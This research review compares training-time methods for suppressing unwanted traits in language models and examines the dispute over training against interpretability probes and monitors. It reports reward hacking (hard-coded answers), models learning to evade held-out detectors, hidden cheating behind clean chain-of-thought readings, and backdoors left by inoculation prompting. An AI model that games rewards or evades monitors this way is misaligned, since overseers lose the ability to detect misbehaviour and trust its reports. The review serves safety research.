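To check that the method works, Bhalla and colleagues used it to make the model more playful. Playfulness rose steadily as they increased the strength from 1 to 32. Average accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points at a strength of 1, by 3.3 at 8 and by 10.7 at 32. At 32, the model solved almost none of a set of logic puzzles.

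They then strengthened a poetic style, but only on about 6,400 pairs of creative writing, or 2.4% of the data. Even at a strength of 64, average accuracy stayed within one point of ordinary DPO, and the model's stories and poems did better on a creative writing benchmark. Restricting an intervention to examples where the concept belongs seems an easy way to limit its side effects.

These experiments show that reward shaping can act on a small part of the data when the concept is clear. They are weaker evidence that scarce data explains the sycophancy failure, because they strengthened a style. The sycophancy run tried to weaken a habit the model had before DPO.

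### A comparison from another group

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared inoculation prompting, preventative steering, CAFT and a KL penalty in supervised fine-tuning. They work at the Center on Long-Term Risk and are independent of Goodfire, but they have a stake in the results because several of them helped develop inoculation prompting and they propose a new method in the paper.

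An *inoculation adapter* is a small set of added weights that Riché and colleagues train on data showing only the unwanted trait. They then freeze the adapter, leave it attached while they train a second set of weights on the real task, and discard it afterwards. The idea is the same as in preventative steering, except that trained weights supply the trait. Two further versions add trainable gates that set how strongly the adapter acts on each token, and one of these also gates the second set of weights.

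The comparison covers nine tasks and five model families. In each task, the data teaches a wanted trait and an unwanted one, both of which carry over to other subjects. In one task, the model trains on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and should learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Including a wanted trait guards against a common flaw in tests of emergent misalignment, where any method that hinders learning or generalisation looks good.

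On average, the KL penalty did worst, even though the researchers chose its best strength separately for each task. CAFT also did worse than prompting and steering. The three kinds of adapter were best at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell how large their advantage is, and the results varied greatly from task to task. The simple adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly, but it also suppressed more of the wanted one.

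The methods differed most clearly on three tasks where a prompt could not bring out the unwanted trait. In the first, the model trained on French text written in a cipher, with the aim that it learn French but not the cipher. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word by 7 places, the second by 8 and so on, so "oui" becomes "vcr". The starting model couldn't write in the cipher on request. In the second task, the model refused to produce hate speech when prompted, and in the third, a base model followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods on these tasks. Preventative steering worked well on two of the three, and the adapters worked well on all three.

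This may also explain why inoculation prompting did not work in Bhalla and colleagues' refusal experiment. The unwanted trait was compliance with harmful requests, and a model that has learned to refuse them may not change its behaviour much when prompted to comply.

Inoculation prompting also left what Riché and colleagues call surprising backdoors. After training, the unwanted trait could return when a prompt contradicted the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared some of its words. The simple adapter left fewer and weaker backdoors. The version with gates on both sets of weights kept the most of the wanted trait but left several backdoors.

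This comparison leaves out filtering, probably because every example shows both traits, so filtering out the unwanted one would leave nothing to train on. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem, where filtering out unwanted behaviour that occurs together with wanted behaviour removes useful training signal and may leave only a small clean set. Filtering did well in the refusal experiment partly because the harmful pairs were a small share of the data and could be separated from the rest.

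### The method families side by side

The table below combines these results with those from earlier sections. Entries marked † are based on the experiments of Bhalla and colleagues, and those marked ‡ on the experiments of Riché and colleagues. Entries marked § are based on other experiments that compared several methods under the same conditions: the comparison of projection, steering and prompting on "evil" data, the benchmark for reward hacking, and the test of gradient routing against a penalty in the reward. Unmarked entries, including the whole compute column, come from studies of a single method or follow from how the method works, so they are a poor basis for ranking.

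| Method | Where it acts | What it needs | Extra compute | Can it reverse a trait? | Off-target effects | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example filtering | Data | A score for each example | One scoring pass | Only if the remaining data pushes the other way† | More refusal of harmless requests than ordinary DPO†; loss of useful examples | Diffuse causes; habits from earlier training; behaviours tied to one kind of prompt† |
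| Token filtering | Loss on single tokens | A detector that is accurate on single tokens | One scoring pass | No, it only stops learning | Other formatting, especially with linear probes† | Traits not tied to particular words† |
| Reward shaping in DPO | Preference loss | A score for each response | One scoring pass | Yes† | Refusal of harmless requests†; other formatting† | Too little signal in the data† |
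| Probe penalty | Loss, through the activations | A probe, with retraining during the run | Probe gradients and retraining | Yes | Evasive or garbled answers | Activations shift past a frozen probe's boundary |
| Probe reward | Reward in reinforcement learning | A probe, preferably trained on the same behaviour§ | One probe pass per response | Yes, if the penalty exceeds the gain | Wrong answers at high strengths§ | Behaviour that the probe misses§ |
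| Gradient projection | Backward pass | A concept direction | Very little | No§ | Slower task learning if the direction is inaccurate | The model learns the trait anyway§ |
| Gradient routing | Backward pass | Labels for some examples | About 5% in one pretraining test | No, it removes only what training added | Loss of some useful skill§ | The full model keeps the trait until training ends |
| CAFT | Forward pass | Directions that a person selects | The search for directions | No, it only stops new reliance | Worse balance of wanted and unwanted traits than steering or prompting‡ | Concepts that also lie along other directions; closely related concepts |
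| Preventative steering | Forward pass | A trait vector | Very little | Yes§ | Loss of harmless habits in the same data§ | Weakened direction after steering on chosen responses†; some models and traits§ |
| Inoculation prompting | Prompt | A prompt that brings out the trait‡ | Almost none | Hardly§ | Loss of harmless habits in the same data§ | Traits that no prompt brings out‡; surprising backdoors‡ |
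| Inoculation adapters | Forward pass | Data that shows the unwanted trait alone | Training of a second adapter | Not shown | Weaker wanted trait, mainly in the simple version‡ | Surprising backdoors, mainly with gates on both sets of weights‡ |

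## Whether tools used in training can still serve as checks

Several of the methods compared above use detectors that a developer might also want for testing the finished model. Critics object that a developer who trains against a detector can no longer use it as evidence about the model, and may need that evidence later.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all training runs produce an honest model, and that a probe kept out of training gives a clean reading for 95% of honest models and 10% of dishonest ones. A clean reading then raises the probability that a model is honest from 50% to about 90%. If the developer instead trains against the probe, and the resulting dishonest models also get a clean reading 95% of the time, a clean reading leaves the probability at 50%.

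The training may also have made honest models more common. If 95% of runs now produced an honest model, the developer would be better off than with the test. But the probe can't show that this has happened, so the developer needs other evidence. In one experiment in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026), runs that differed only in their random seed all ended with a median score of zero on the monitor used in training, but gamed the task in 9% to 93% of responses.

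### The "most forbidden technique"

The objection's popular name comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He distinguishes an AI's output, the method that produces it, and the technique people use to analyse that method. He argues that developers should train only on the output, because they need the analysis technique to detect misbehaviour, and training on its results teaches the model to defeat the technique.

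Much of the worry about using training tools as checks comes from work on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Researchers at OpenAI found that penalising suspicious reasoning can remove visible evidence of cheating faster than it removes the cheating.

In early 2026, users of the forum LessWrong applied the objection to Goodfire. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and worked on CAFT, replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He considers losing a test the critics' strongest concern but rejects a general ban. He argues that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that whether internals are a worse measure than outputs is an empirical question. He also doubts that interpretability is a useful test yet, since he knows of no lie detector he trusts. His doubt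 is fair for current tools, but it only partly answers the critics, who want to preserve a test that may become good enough later.

One commenter on Nanda's post explained why internals might be a special case. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought that led to it, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the activations, but one who trains on the activations has nothing further back to check if the training goes wrong. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, and that one may keep working when another fails.

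Another comment pointed out that reward models, which developers have used for years, are essentially linear probes on a network's last layer and do not seem to have ruined interpretability. But a reward model normally scores a response using its own activations, so the comparison mainly supports probes that read a frozen copy of the model being trained, as in the work on feature rewards.

### Separate tools for training and testing

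Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing. A training tool has to run at every step, so it must use little compute, whereas a developer can use much more for one thorough test before release. McGrath suggests SAEs and similar decompositions for training. For testing, he would reserve activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that investigate a model at length.

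McGrath concedes that the tools may not be different enough from one another. The most successful ones so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, and several could fail at once if a model represented a concept in a form that none of them can express. He therefore puts more hope in flexible tools such as activation oracles, although a powerful tool may recover a concept that the model doesn't use. He describes all these solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier training run.

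The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo sets a stricter condition. In a statement quoted in *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against* (Yudelson, 2026), he says developers need some held-out test of what a model is really thinking, and adds that "you don't train on anything remotely similar to it either". This would allow a split like McGrath's if the testing tools are different enough from the training tools. An SAE and an activation oracle work very differently, but both read the same activations. Whether that makes them too similar depends on how their errors are related.

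### How closely two detectors fail together

Two detectors can miss the same cases. Suppose each misses 10% of cheating responses, and training against the first eliminates all the cheating it catches, leaving only the cheating it misses. If the detectors' errors are independent, the second still catches 90% of what remains. If the second misses half of what the first misses, it catches only 50%, even though it caught 90% of all cheating before training. A developer can estimate this overlap in advance by running the second detector on known cases of cheating that the first one missed.

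Training a model against one detector can also make another detector less accurate. Yudelson tested this with Qwen3-8B on the programming tasks from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, where the model can hard-code the expected answer. The detectors were two probes and two language models, the weaker with an AUROC of 0.90 and the stronger with 0.99. The reward included a penalty from one detector, and the others were not used in training. Each language model judged either the answer alone or the answer and the chain of thought. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so their scores could change only if the text changed.

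Yudelson measures how well a detector separates cheating from honest responses by the distance between their average scores, in standard deviations:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{cheating}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}}{\sigma}$$

If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, the AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If all scores fall by the same amount, d′ and the AUROC stay the same, and a new threshold restores the detector's performance. If d′ falls, no threshold can fully restore that performance.

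Some detectors got worse even though they weren't used in training. Compared with runs that had no penalty, training against a probe lowered d′ for all the language model monitors, perhaps by more than for the other probe. Training against the weaker language model degraded the probes, while training against the stronger one made most other detectors better at telling cheating from honest work. Yudelson could not have predicted the direction of these effects between probes and language models. The error bars are wide, and the evidence comes from a few dozen runs of one model in one environment.

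Such damage occurred in one run where the penalty came from the weaker language model, which read both the reasoning and the answer. The trained model learned to declare hundreds of times that its code was perfect, even in honest solutions, so those began to look suspicious too. For the stronger language model reading the same text, d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 (equivalent to a drop in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.81). Both probes became unable to separate honest solutions from the others, although nothing in this run had trained on activations. Banning training against internals would therefore not be enough to keep probes accurate.

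Other evidence is also mixed. Zhou and Tao cite two studies from 2025 in which models that learned to evade activation monitors also evaded probes they had not encountered in training. But in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models to make the chain of thought more informative about the final output, and this training also made activation probes better at predicting unsafe behaviour, even though it did not use them.

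Nanda worries most about probes that the trainer keeps refitting during the run, because they might push the model toward representations that no probe can read. The results so far go against this prediction. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues found that fresh linear probes still detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before, and they present this as evidence against a categorical ban on training against probes. But their runs lasted only about 50 steps, and a fresh probe of the same kind is about the least independent test available. Fitting one also requires examples correctly labelled as honest or dishonest, which researchers have in an experiment but developers lack when they are looking for deception that nobody has noticed.

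### When honest behaviour is easy to find

How strongly training favors evading a detector depends on what else the model could do to earn the reward. Nanda argues that an intervention has to withstand the full pressure of training if the model can perform well only by defeating it. If an honest solution earns nearly as much reward, the intervention only has to outweigh the small difference. In the formula for probe rewards, this difference is ΔR, the extra task reward from cheating.

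The experiments fit this argument. In the work on feature rewards, the model could always retract a claim it was unsure of, and the probes still worked on the trained model. In Yudelson's environment, models that stayed honest passed only about 60% of the tasks, so hard-coding increased reward on the rest, and some models learned to cheat despite the penalty. But these experiments also differ in many other ways. Wong and colleagues varied the difficulty within one environment and found less hacking on easier problems, but nobody appears to have done this while also tracking held-out detectors.

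If the argument is right, results from easy tasks are weak evidence about the cases where developers would most want a check, such as long, difficult tasks where honest attempts often fail. The purpose of the training would also matter. Nanda expects little harm from using a model's internals to make it write cleaner code or adapt to a user's culture, but more from using them to prevent reward hacking, because that might damage detectors of deception.

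### Which methods use up a detector

The objection applies fully to a probe penalty, because the gradient passes through the probe and directly indicates how to change the network's activations to lower the probe's score. With a probe reward, training has to find low-scoring responses by sampling. One commenter on Nanda's post suspects that the reward is worse for other detectors, because evasion learned by changing the text may fool many probes, while a gradient through one probe may break only that one. Yudelson's results make this plausible, but they don't include a comparison with a probe penalty.

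Filtering and the DPO version of reward shaping use fixed scores on fixed data, so training can't find new responses that the detector misses. The model can still learn from examples the detector missed, as the lie detector experiments showed for preference labels. The detector may well miss the resulting behaviour for the same reason, so passing the detector's check is weak evidence that the training worked.

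Steering can make a detector misleading even though it doesn't optimise against the detector's score. One model that Grant and colleagues steered was still partly "evil" after training, although its activations lay further from the "evil" side than the original model's. A developer who checked only the persona vector would have concluded that training had made the model less malicious. CAFT and gradient projection don't optimise against a detector's score either, but if the model learns the trait along other directions, a detector that reads only the blocked direction may miss it.

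Gradient routing seems to preserve the detector best among the methods that need one, because the monitor in GRAFT never affects the reward. Inoculation prompting uses no internal detector, so it keeps probes out of the training signal, although any fine-tuning can cause drift.

### Proposed conditions

The more moderate people in the dispute would allow some training on internals under certain conditions. Yudelson asks developers to have empirical or theoretical reasons to believe that a held-out detector will still work after training, rather than assume it will because they left it out. In these experiments, detectors mostly degraded gradually, so checking them several times during a run could catch the problem early. But a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the held-out detectors look good is also optimising against them.

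*Don't You Mean the Most Conditionally Forbidden Technique?* proposes that developers train against a detector last and do no capabilities training afterwards, since that could build on whatever the detector missed. The post imagines a robot that removes people whose brain activity shows anger. If it did this generation after generation, people would evolve to be just as angry in ways the robot could not read, but if it did so only once, its measurements would still be accurate when it chose whom to remove. Developers can also evaluate the model from before this training. Training against the detector last reduces the opportunity for evasion to develop, but even a single selection favours whatever the detector misses, and a test of the earlier model doesn't show what the final one will do.

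*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* considers a third proposal, in which a system's beliefs form a separate learned structure that the reward cannot directly manipulate. A detector that reads those beliefs would be harder to corrupt. Current language models have no such clean separation. Running the detector on a frozen copy gives it similar protection, but it then reads the original model instead of the one in training.

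### Commercial interests and developers' policies

Goodfire has a financial interest in the outcome. According to The Cognitive Revolution, it raised $150 million in early 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and its researchers produced much of the evidence that training on internals can work, including the feature rewards. McGrath and Balsam acknowledge in the interview that the methods are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models today, but critics on LessWrong suspect that selling to frontier developers is the company's most likely way to justify its valuation. Nanda doubts this, because there are only about five potential customers and each could probably rebuild the methods for less than Goodfire would want to charge.

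Another critic worries more about the developers themselves, and expects them to adopt any technique that appears to solve reward hacking unless someone proves that it damages their detectors. This critic thinks the developers should have to prove that it doesn't. Nanda replies that outside researchers could easily test for such damage.

The large AI developers do not appear to have published policies on training against internals. Nanda describes the convention in early 2026 as allowing training on behaviour and discouraging training on the chain of thought, while largely ignoring internals. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI warn that the chain of thought's usefulness for detecting misbehaviour may be fragile under different training procedures, and they propose ways to track it.

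A policy would also require developers to know what their training optimises. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, argues that developers can unintentionally put pressure on a held-out signal in many ways. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it let a grader see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, and its investigation found no clear damage. In a review of that investigation, Redwood Research accepts that the evidence rules out a huge effect, but argues that an influence on the grader too weak for OpenAI's methods to detect could still have seriously reduced how much the chain of thought reveals.
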